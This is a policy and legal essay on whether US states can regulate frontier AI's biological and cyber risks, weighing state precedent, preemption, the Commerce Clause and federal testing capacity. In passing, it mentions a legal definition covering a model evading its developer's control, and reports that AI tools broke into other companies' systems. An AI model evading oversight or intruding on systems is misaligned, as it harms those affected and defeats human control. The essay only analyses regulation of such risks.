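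The statute lets CISA decide which companies in critical industries are covered. Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026) calls the statutory definition "broad and vague". That description has some merit, since CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover more than 300,000 organizations.

Congress wrote the act assuming that states would keep regulating. A state may not use a report obtained only through CISA to penalize the company that filed it, unless the state lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. This gives states a reason to accept the CISA report instead of requiring a separate one.

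An older federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about threats with one another and with the government. It overrides state laws that restrict this sharing but leaves most other state cybersecurity law alone. Congress has extended it only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The same bill would therefore have strengthened cooperation with the states on cyberattacks while suspending their laws on AI development.

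Federal money for state cybersecurity has become scarcer. In 2021 Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, worth $1 billion over four years. States had to spend at least 80 percent of their grants on services for local governments, which led many to extend help beyond their own agencies, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). The program expired in September 2025. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the House advanced a bill to renew it through 2033, but that the Senate didn't take it up.

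The federal government has also withdrawn part of its funding from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provided free monitoring and other help to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators, including hospitals and utilities. For a time, states couldn't spend even their remaining federal grants on the center's services. The Federal Emergency Management Agency relaxed that ban in July 2026, letting states buy individual services but not memberships that bundle them, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026).

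These cuts fit badly with the preparedness order, which promised states federal support, and they affect small towns most. *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a survey in which state technology chiefs' concerns included unreliable funding and the limited resources of smaller jurisdictions. In November, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the grants, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). The national association of state technology chiefs made the same request in August, in a letter that also urged Congress not to broadly preempt state AI laws.

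Some states are expanding their own cybersecurity capacity. When a cyberattack overwhelmed St. Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. New York passed a law that year requiring local governments to report cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

Texas has made the largest commitment, creating the Texas Cyber Command in San Antonio in June 2025 with about $135 million for its first two years. The command gathers intelligence on threats, investigates attacks, and helps state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, respond and recover. It has no authority over companies whose AI models attackers use.

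## Does the precedent carry over to AI developers?

Boston inspects laboratories, New York examines insurers and New Jersey checks chemical plants because a disaster could start or strike at the organizations they oversee. A frontier AI developer's link to a disaster is less direct, since its model might help a stranger make a pathogen or break into a water plant in another state. The states' record therefore supports their authority over AI developers only if that difference doesn't matter much.

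### The argument in premises

The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States lawfully regulate biological and cyber risks.
2. Biological and cyber harms that AI helps cause are risks of the same kind.
3. A kind of risk that states lawfully regulate is not exclusively federal.
4. So the biological and cyber risks of AI are not exclusively federal.

Hardly anyone has published the argument in this form. Frazier and Antoine Langrée, a student of law and transatlantic affairs, state it most clearly, though they reject it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), an essay on the website of FEE, a free-market foundation, they note that states have enforced quarantines since the country's founding and ask whether AI laws are "just extensions of such public health measures". They answer that the police power has limits, and that AI safety laws are more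 likely than quarantines to exceed them.

Supporters of the state laws usually cite other precedents. J.B. Branch, in Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026), relies on consumer protection, car safety and labor law. According to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, a bipartisan letter to Congress in November 2025 stressed scams, mental health and children. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* does address catastrophic risk, objecting that a moratorium would block laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage, but its other examples are lending, self-driving cars and workplace surveillance.

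After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), also drew its historical lessons from other fields, namely the internet, consumer products and energy. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the House, acknowledged that federal action would be preferable, according to the law firm Akerman. His argument for state action depends on Congress not having acted, and would lose its force once Congress did.

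### Which premises hold

The first premise is well supported. The strongest evidence comes from epidemics and from cybersecurity at financial firms. The evidence from laboratories is weaker because few states regulate them closely.

The third premise is true almost by definition if "exclusively federal" means that the Constitution bars states from the subject. It is less reliable where Congress has made a subject exclusively federal by statute, because statutes usually divide authority by company or activity. New York can fine an insurer for weak cybersecurity but not a national bank, even if the same hackers attack both. So a state that can regulate one source of a danger can't necessarily regulate the others. No federal statute yet puts frontier developers outside state authority in this way, so the premise holds for now.

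Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. In its favor, an anthrax attack would send victims to the same hospitals whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot. The law also often treats AI like any other tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that federal rules on medical devices, lending and employment apply equally to AI systems. Similarly, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

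But two risks can lead to the same harm and still call for different kinds of regulation. A health officer can isolate a patient, and an examiner can make an insurer fix its passwords. To reduce the chance of an AI-assisted attack, a state has to regulate an AI developer that will probably never meet the attacker.

The premise also covers fewer risks than the state laws do. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, and nothing in the history of laboratories or banks closely resembles that. California would have to defend that part of the law under its general police power, which doesn't depend on a precedent for each new danger.

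### Regulating upstream

The best-known version of the objection is *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024), from June 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished rules on AI models themselves, rules on particular uses of them, and rules on harmful conduct with any tool. They would let states differ over uses, such as AI in job searches, but wanted Congress to preempt state rules on models, including licenses, mandatory safety standards and most liability for what users do.

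Under this scheme, states have mostly regulated uses and conduct. A quarantine restricts what people do, while Boston's permits and Part 500 govern particular workplaces and firms. Part 500 affects software suppliers only through their financial clients. The closest biological equivalent to regulating a model is regulating DNA synthesis, and the California and New York bills on that subject have not become law.

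States sometimes regulate a general-purpose tool because of what criminals might do with it. Texas long required permits for sales of ordinary laboratory glassware, such as flasks, because people used it to make illegal drugs. State courts have also held out-of-state manufacturers liable. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver recover damages from a Michigan carmaker that had sold the car only to a dealer. Just Security adds that manufacturers have long faced liability under state law for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely.

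Ball and Rozenshtein anticipate the comparison with cars. They argue that everyone can tell a brake failure from a driver looking at a phone, but nobody yet knows what a reasonable safety standard for a general-purpose model would be. If someone uses ChatGPT to write a phishing email to a power plant, it isn't obvious that OpenAI caused the attack. They would therefore presume that users are responsible for what they do with a model, but let a plaintiff prove otherwise. This was a strong argument against SB 1047, which would have made developers give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause a mass-casualty event. It is much weaker against the three laws that have been enacted, which mostly let each company choose its own safety measures but require it to publish them.

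They consider it a more fundamental problem that California's legislature could set the whole country's tolerance for AI risk, because most of the leading companies are there, even though most Americans can't vote there. They think models need national standards, like electrical outlets and cellular connections. The comparison to phones is fair, because federal regulators control the airwaves. Outlets fit the argument less well, because a private association writes the National Electrical Code, which generally becomes law only where states and cities adopt it. Outlets are nearly uniform across the country even though states kept their authority over them.

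Like the White House's request for preemption, the article is about who should decide, not whether states have the power to act.

Ball has since come to accept much of the states' view of the risk and how to address it, but he wants Congress to write the rule. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after a period in the Trump administration, he accepted that frontier AI can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, and judged the danger large enough to merit "modest policy action". His draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, builds on California's law and would require frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce such risks. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from passing four kinds of new laws aimed at AI developers, including disclosure mandates.

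### One training run for fifty states

According to Frazier, a pig farmer can build new pens to satisfy Californians, but training one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else would be "a billion dollar undertaking". A state rule that changed the training run would change the product for the whole country, and Frazier argues that a state's authority ends at its border.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the Supreme Court's main recent decision on the Dormant Commerce Clause. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had too little room to turn around. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost of changing barns. Producers said compliance would raise their costs by 9.2 percent, but they did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers.

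The producers lost, but the justices' split leaves room for later cases. All nine rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. That left the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which even an evenhanded law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, agreed with two colleagues that judges can't weigh economic costs against a moral interest in the treatment of animals.

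That reasoning might help a challenger to an AI safety law. Such a law is meant to save lives and prevent damage, and federal agencies routinely put a dollar value on both. Barrett might therefore be willing to weigh costs against benefits in an AI case, though she was not willing to in *Ross*.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that the balance would go against the states. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They note that pork producers could convert all their barns, convert some, or stop selling in California. But an AI developer can't keep a freely downloadable model out of New York, can't publish a safety plan about one state's risks alone, and can't pass on its costs by raising the price of a free product. They also doubt that paperwork improves safety.

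Perault and Ramaswamy's best point is the one about downloadable models. Their point about price is weak for the companies with the heaviest duties, because those duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They were also writing about an earlier version of RAISE and were mainly worried about start-ups, most of which the final thresholds exclude.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, calls the Commerce Clause case against these laws meritless. He argues that whether safety plans work is a policy judgment for legislators. He also notes that in *Pike* the Court struck down a rule meant to protect the reputation of Arizona's cantaloupe growers, and distinguished it from safety laws, where it had "long recognized" local regulation. He thinks a state would probably lose if it put heavy duties on out-of-state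 developers and exempted its own. "Meritless" is a little too strong after *Ross*, and courts have struck down state safety rules for trucks and trains, but Bullock is probably right that the Commerce Clause challenge would fail.

None of the three laws requires a separate training run. A company can write a safety framework, report an incident and hire an auditor without retraining a model, so complying is easier than rebuilding a barn. Frazier's contrast would matter a great deal if a state ordered developers to remove virology papers from their training data, because they couldn't easily do that only for that state's customers.

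*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues more broadly for the states that AI companies, like websites, can adapt their products to each state, and that the Dormant Commerce Clause "does not presume national uniformity". In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online, partly because publishers couldn't tell which readers were in New York. Websites can now usually identify a user's location, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law after observing how much the internet had changed.

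This argument is convincing for chatbot warnings, age checks and other features that a company can switch on by location. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for several weeks in 2023 during a dispute with the country's privacy regulator. The argument is less useful for SB 53, because a company has one set of safety practices and can't show its framework only to Californians. For that law, states would do better to argue that the burden is small. *Paxton* was also a free speech case, so it supports the essay's point about technology more than its point about commerce.

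Frazier and Langrée propose a stricter test. They say quarantines are valid because they apply to local people or arrivals and directly reduce a local danger, while SB 53 and RAISE regulate companies before deployment and offer residents only diffuse protection. But Louisiana's quarantine turned away a French ship, at considerable cost to its foreign owner. A state also still has an interest in preventing an epidemic when people elsewhere would benefit. Their essay refers to the federal government's "exclusive authority over interstate commerce", but that authority is not exclusive under current law, or California would have lost the pork case.

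No court has applied these tests to a frontier safety law. In April 2026, a court blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI Act in a suit that *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) counts as the Justice Department's first win. But Colorado's attorney general had already agreed to pause enforcement, so the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end.

### Authority that Congress chose to preserve

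Defenders of federal control can also point out that many state powers over these risks survive because Congress protected them, through savings clauses for quarantine, financial data and the electric grid. Congress can therefore decline to preserve state authority over AI.

Adam Thierer told a House subcommittee at its hearing on “AI at a Crossroads” that Congress has displaced state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, find that Congress has had to decide whether to preempt state law many times over the past century.

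But the objection doesn't contradict the argument from precedent, whose conclusion is only that AI risk is not exclusively federal now. A savings clause preserves a power the state already had.

Some defenders of the states make the opposite mistake. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that federal agencies may not preempt a state's authority to regulate AI within its borders. It relies partly on *Murphy v. NCAA* but acknowledges that the federal government may regulate individuals under its enumerated powers. A federal AI law that regulated individuals under those powers could displace state law.

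### What states ask of laboratories, banks and developers

The frontier laws ask less of companies than many older state safety rules do.

| | Laboratories and financial firms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Boston requires a permit for higher-risk laboratories, and New York licenses insurers | No state approves a model or its safety framework before release |
| Safety plan | Part 500 sets specific requirements, such as multi-factor authentication | The developer chooses its own measures and publishes them |
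| Incident reports | 72 hours under Part 500, and 24 hours for a ransom payment | 72 hours in New York; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside checks | City inspectors in Boston and state examiners in New York | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028; none required in California or New York |
| Certification | Two senior officers certify compliance each year or admit noncompliance | No equivalent in California's law |

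The contrast is greatest for safety standards. Boston holds laboratories to the federal biosafety manual, while Illinois auditors will check whether AI developers comply with the developers' own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with a vague or undemanding framework could therefore pass its audit more easily than one that promised more.

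Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois also requires auditors to be screened for conflicts of interest and large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems. Employees who use it are entitled to monthly updates. California's whistleblower protections are less thorough, and New York's law has none. In all three states, a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to DLA Piper (2026).

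Light duties help the states under *Pike*, because a court has less burden to weigh. Some people who usually distrust regulation also support them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A state that can require a permit can't necessarily require a published plan, because required publication raises a First Amendment problem that a permit usually doesn't. Perault and Ramaswamy cite recent federal appeals court decisions against disclosure laws for social media companies, and a developer could argue that California is likewise forcing it to speak. Part 500 is less exposed to this objection because firms send their incident reports to a regulator, not the public. But the First Amendment also binds Congress, so the objection would threaten the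 FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules too, and it doesn't support the claim that the subject is exclusively federal.

### Why New York and California chose different agencies

New York's legislature wanted developers to send their audit reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The final deal with Governor Hochul instead put a new AI office with power to write rules inside the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In her signing memo, Hochul promised an office to receive incident reports but didn't explain why it should be part of a financial regulator.

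New York most likely put the new office in NYDFS because the department already does similar work under Part 500, which has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as RAISE. An AI developer isn't a financial firm, but the office can borrow the department's methods.

Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency services office, which also houses the state's cybersecurity center. Zhang and colleagues see the 24-hour deadline for reporting the most dangerous incidents as a way for the state to respond quickly to emergencies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode who worked on SB 53, told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the law should make companies guard against catastrophic risks and "have government prepare for that". The emergency office doesn't supervise developers the way NYDFS supervises insurers, and the attorney general sues for penalties.

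Zhang and colleagues compare preventive AI rules to fire-resistant building codes, and emergency response to fire escapes. New York placed its AI office in a financial regulator, which mostly enforces preventive rules and isn't organized to respond to an outbreak. California sends its AI reports to an emergency office, which mostly responds to emergencies and has less practice at checking whether a company is following its own plan.

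The placement gives the second premise some support, since both states are treating AI incidents as an extension of risks they already manage. If a court applied the *Garamendi* footnote, the placement could help show that the states are acting within their traditional competence. It wouldn't prove much alone, because a legislature can't make foreign policy a local matter by assigning it to an existing state agency.

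### A California rule for a California developer

Suppose a company in San Francisco finds during testing that its new model can guide an untrained person through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. SB 53 requires the company to have a published framework for handling such a risk and to publish a transparency report when it releases the model.

The states' case is strongest when California regulates an AI developer within its own borders, as Boston does when it inspects a university laboratory. The police power plainly covers the danger, and the law doesn't favor local companies over outsiders. California's own industry bears much of the cost, which gives the state's politicians a reason to be careful. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that this pressure works.

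The rule will still affect people elsewhere. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the de facto national standard. But state laws often have national effects when an industry is concentrated in one place. Delaware's corporate law governs the internal affairs of most large American companies, although very few of their shareholders can vote there. The argument from precedent shows that the Constitution doesn't reserve the subject to Congress, but it doesn't settle Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that the arrangement is undemocratic, which only Congress can resolve.

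### A New York rule for an out-of-state developer

Now suppose the company is in Seattle, trains its models in Texas, and sells subscriptions to banks and hospitals in New York. RAISE requires it to publish a framework and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, even if the incident happens in Texas.

States routinely regulate companies in this position, as Massachusetts does with its data-security rules and California did with the Utah mortgage company. Under *Ross*, New York can set conditions for selling in its market even when they affect how a company operates elsewhere. The argument from precedent is therefore nearly as strong as it was in California.

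The precedent is much weaker if the developer has no business in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy describe a company that posts a model online for free, and a stranger who then uses it to offer a service in New York. The version of RAISE they examined covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so the developer might have been liable even if it had forbidden use there. A court might well find that New York had exceeded its authority. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota law that controlled what drugmakers charged wholesalers in sales outside the state for drugs that would end up in Minnesota. Quarantines and breach-notification laws offer New York little support here, since they apply to people who arrive in the state or companies that hold its residents' data.

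Nearly all companies with revenue above $500 million have customers in New York, so the problem may rarely arise under the current thresholds. It would be more serious if a state extended the same duties to small developers or to university researchers who publish their models.

### Two states with incompatible duties

The frontier laws don't yet conflict in this way. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that they have nearly identical definitions and requirements. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". DLA Piper reports that where California and New York differed, Illinois generally chose the stronger version. The different reporting deadlines are inconvenient, but a company can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest one.

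Illinois has also tried to prevent conflicting regulations. A company that complies with a substantially equivalent federal law automatically satisfies the Illinois one, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statute declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so cities can't make their own rules the way Cambridge did for genetic engineering in 1977. Illinois legislators evidently share some of the White House's worry about a patchwork of rules, at least within Illinois.

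A real conflict is easy to imagine, though. One state might require developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests so that outside scientists could check them. Another might forbid publication because the results could help terrorists. Both laws would be reasonable attempts to prevent the same catastrophe, but no company could obey both.

The states' long record of regulation can't resolve a conflict between their laws, because each state can cite it in support of its own. A court would have to turn to the Dormant Commerce Clause, where the closest precedent is *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing between them would have had to change its equipment. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Illinois rule, which had no proven safety advantage and differed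 from the rules in nearly every other state.

A court might be less confident about AI, where it would be hard to know whether secrecy or publication was safer. Congress could settle the matter by choosing one rule, and it has good reason to do so before such a conflict arises. But even *Bibb* didn't make truck safety exclusively federal, since Illinois lost only its mudguard rule and kept its general power to regulate road safety.

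## Do states have the expertise, information and reach?

States may have the power to regulate frontier AI and still do it badly. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws, but its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, doesn't want states to go much further. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he argues that states should not have to manage major national security risks or carry out "highly technical reviews". He would leave those to federal experts, who have more resources and access to classified systems.

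The objection that states lack expertise, information and reach covers several separate problems. A state may not employ people who can test a frontier model, and it may not see secret intelligence about planned attacks. Its agencies may have little experience writing technical rules, and it can't control what happens outside its borders. A proposal that solves one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

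### Bullock's argument for federal capacity

Bullock makes the most careful version of the argument, in five steps:

1. Within ten years, and possibly within two, AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security.
2. If that happens, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating. It has far more expertise, money and regulatory experience than any state. It is also the only government that the country can realistically trust, constitutionally and practically, with complicated national security projects.
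4. An agency can't build that kind of competence in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start hiring experts and gaining regulatory experience as soon as possible.

The conclusion is that the federal government should build up its own capacity, which is compatible with states keeping theirs. The fourth step is the strongest, because an agency that has never regulated AI will struggle to start in the middle of an emergency. The third step is weaker where it appeals to the Constitution. Running a secret weapons-testing program is clearly a federal job, but a law that requires a company to publish a safety plan isn't a national security project in the same sense.

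### Who writes the rules for auditors

Illinois's audit requirement is Bullock's main example of what states can't do well. Auditors there will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but AI safety auditing is very new. No Illinois agency has explicit power to write rules to fill the gap.

The developer also pays its auditor. An auditor who asks hard questions may lose the client to one who doesn't, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. Eventually, only the possibility of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage a developer from hiring an auditor who approves everything.

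The draft Great American AI Act would have let a federal agency grant and revoke auditors' licenses, set minimum requirements for audits and write rules on conflicts of interest. Accounting offers some support for doing this nationally. States license accountants, but Congress created a national board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

Part of the problem in Illinois is a drafting choice, though. The legislature could give an agency power to write rules, as New York did in the RAISE Act. Bullock doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks no state agency can match the Commerce Department's experience. That is too sweeping a claim about state regulators in general, since the Federal Trade Commission copied New York's Part 500. But NYDFS had supervised banks and insurers for years before it wrote those rules. It has no such history with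 AI developers, and experience examining insurers' password controls is little help in assessing a model's virology capabilities.

### Staff and money

The federal office that Lehane and Bullock both want to strengthen is small and has had a chaotic year. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

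Congress gave the federal AI security center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other funding, and considers even that too small for the center's tasks.

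In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Representative Obernolte, its sponsor, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right number. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center may hire. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the larger budget, according to FedScoop, so party politics doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

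Some states spend much more on related work. Texas gave its Cyber Command $135 million for two years, nearly seven times the center's annual rate, though the command defends against attacks and doesn't test AI models. Neither the center nor the New York and California offices that handle frontier AI appear to publish a headcount, so their staff sizes can't be compared directly.

The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over the center as well, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. An official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according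 to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

The Associated Press reported in November that some critics worry White House control could lead officials to soften findings the industry dislikes, while others think it could bring the center more money and prominence. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives a person attempting a task. The Associated Press's report that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too strong.

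The center's troubles weaken the case for removing state laws now, because federal expertise protects the public only if the government applies it to AI. The troubles don't show that states have better experts, since the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories employ specialists whom no state could match.

The expertise a state needs also depends on the job. Testing whether a model can help somebody make a virus takes biologists, AI engineers and secure facilities, but none of the three state laws requires officials to do that. A much smaller staff can receive incident reports, read safety frameworks and sue a company that broke its own promises, although officials still need to recognize when a framework makes no sense.

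### Secret information

A Fox News (2026) opinion article claims that states acting alone often have to wait for harm and then hold companies liable, because prevention requires expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. This is wrong about existing state laws, which require developers to plan before anything goes wrong, but mostly right about testing for the worst dangers. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work may need weapons data that the government rightly keeps secret.

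President Trump used this advantage for cybersecurity in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

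The program's classified tests cover hacking but not biological weapons, and the states are worried about both. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention sharing them with states. Under a separate provision, federal officials are to help state and local authorities get defensive tools, which may include the frontier models.

The federal government could share the results of classified tests with states without taking over their regulation. Since 2010 it has had a formal program for giving security clearances to state and local officials. A few cleared officials in California and New York could learn that a model had failed a classified test, even if they couldn't see the test itself. Chemical security is a precedent for dividing the work this way. Only federal officials could check plant workers against the terrorist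 watchlist, while New Jersey set its own rules for the plants.

California can also require information that the federal program can't. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Companies whose models cross the law's threshold must also report incidents to the state. The federal reviews are voluntary, so Meta could decline to join them. In June the White House was still urging it to accept reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted, according to *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026).

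The administration finished designing the tests by August 3, close to the order's 60-day deadline. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. More than a month later, the administration still hadn't released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

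Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing the tests would help developers train models to pass them and might help attackers. But the government could publish who must make each decision, the deadline for making it, and what a company can do if it disagrees. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the program works, and a state can't safely rely on it in place of its own rules.

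### The Fable order

The federal government can do much more than any state. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the testing order, it barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

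The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began regaining access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

No state has a comparable power over exports, and none of the three state laws sets up a system for pulling a model off the market within hours. The episode is strong evidence that the federal government has the reach to deal with an emergency, which would have been valuable if Fable had posed an immediate danger.

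The order is much weaker evidence of good judgment. Bullock notes that whether it was wise depends on whom one believes about the vulnerability that prompted it. He objects that officials appeared to be caught by surprise, relied on powers of uncertain legality and gave the company no due process. The order was also poorly suited to its purpose, because it was aimed at foreigners but the company had no quick way to tell them apart from American customers, who all lost access too.

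The testing order had expressly avoided creating a mandatory license for new models. Export controls rest on separate legal authority, so the two actions didn't formally contradict each other. But for eighteen days Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its most powerful models to the public, under a process nobody had set out in advance. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so companies have few ways to challenge such an order in court.

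The lack of a federal statute matters most here. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, but with a time limit and under a standard that Congress had debated. SB 53 gives California much less power, but it gives companies much clearer notice of their duties than the Fable order did. An ideal system would combine federal reach with rules that companies can read beforehand.

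### Effects across borders

Limited geographic reach is the hardest weakness for states to fix. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. NIST lists the federal center's assessment of it. California can't practically make Z.ai publish a safety framework, and it has no diplomats to negotiate with China. The federal government can restrict trade, share warnings with allies and try to reach international agreements, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded either.

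One state's policies can also affect other states, as uncoordinated lockdowns did in 2020. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an economic theory that assigns each problem to the most local government that can manage it and would bear all the effects of its decision. On that theory, states should govern AI in uses such as housing and insurance, where conditions differ from state to state and local officials know the market. Regulating the development of general-purpose models looks more like a federal task, because companies spend heavily to build one product for everybody.

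The theory is a good reason not to depend on states alone, but a weaker reason to abolish their laws when there is no federal law to replace them. Many of the leading developers are in California, and nearly all of them sell to New Yorkers, so a few states can reach much of the American industry. Residents of other states get some of the protection even if their own states pass no laws. Ball and Rozenshtein's complaint that Californians are deciding for everyone else is weaker as long as the laws mostly require paperwork.

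### How Congress divided authority over earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to restrain a state whose rule might bind everyone else, or to draw on federal expertise. Their main examples of the third reason are drugs and nuclear power. Few states could match the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where thousands of scientists work, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

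These examples support a strong federal role in testing frontier models, which the article recommends. But the FDA was already decades old when Congress restricted state rules on medical devices in 1976. Preempting state AI laws for the sake of a $10 million center would give up existing state rules in exchange for expertise that Congress has barely begun to fund.

The article also finds that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and typically supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have preempted an entire area without supplying a federal rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that this history doesn't show what Congress should do. They also warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics have said of both the FDA and the nuclear commission.

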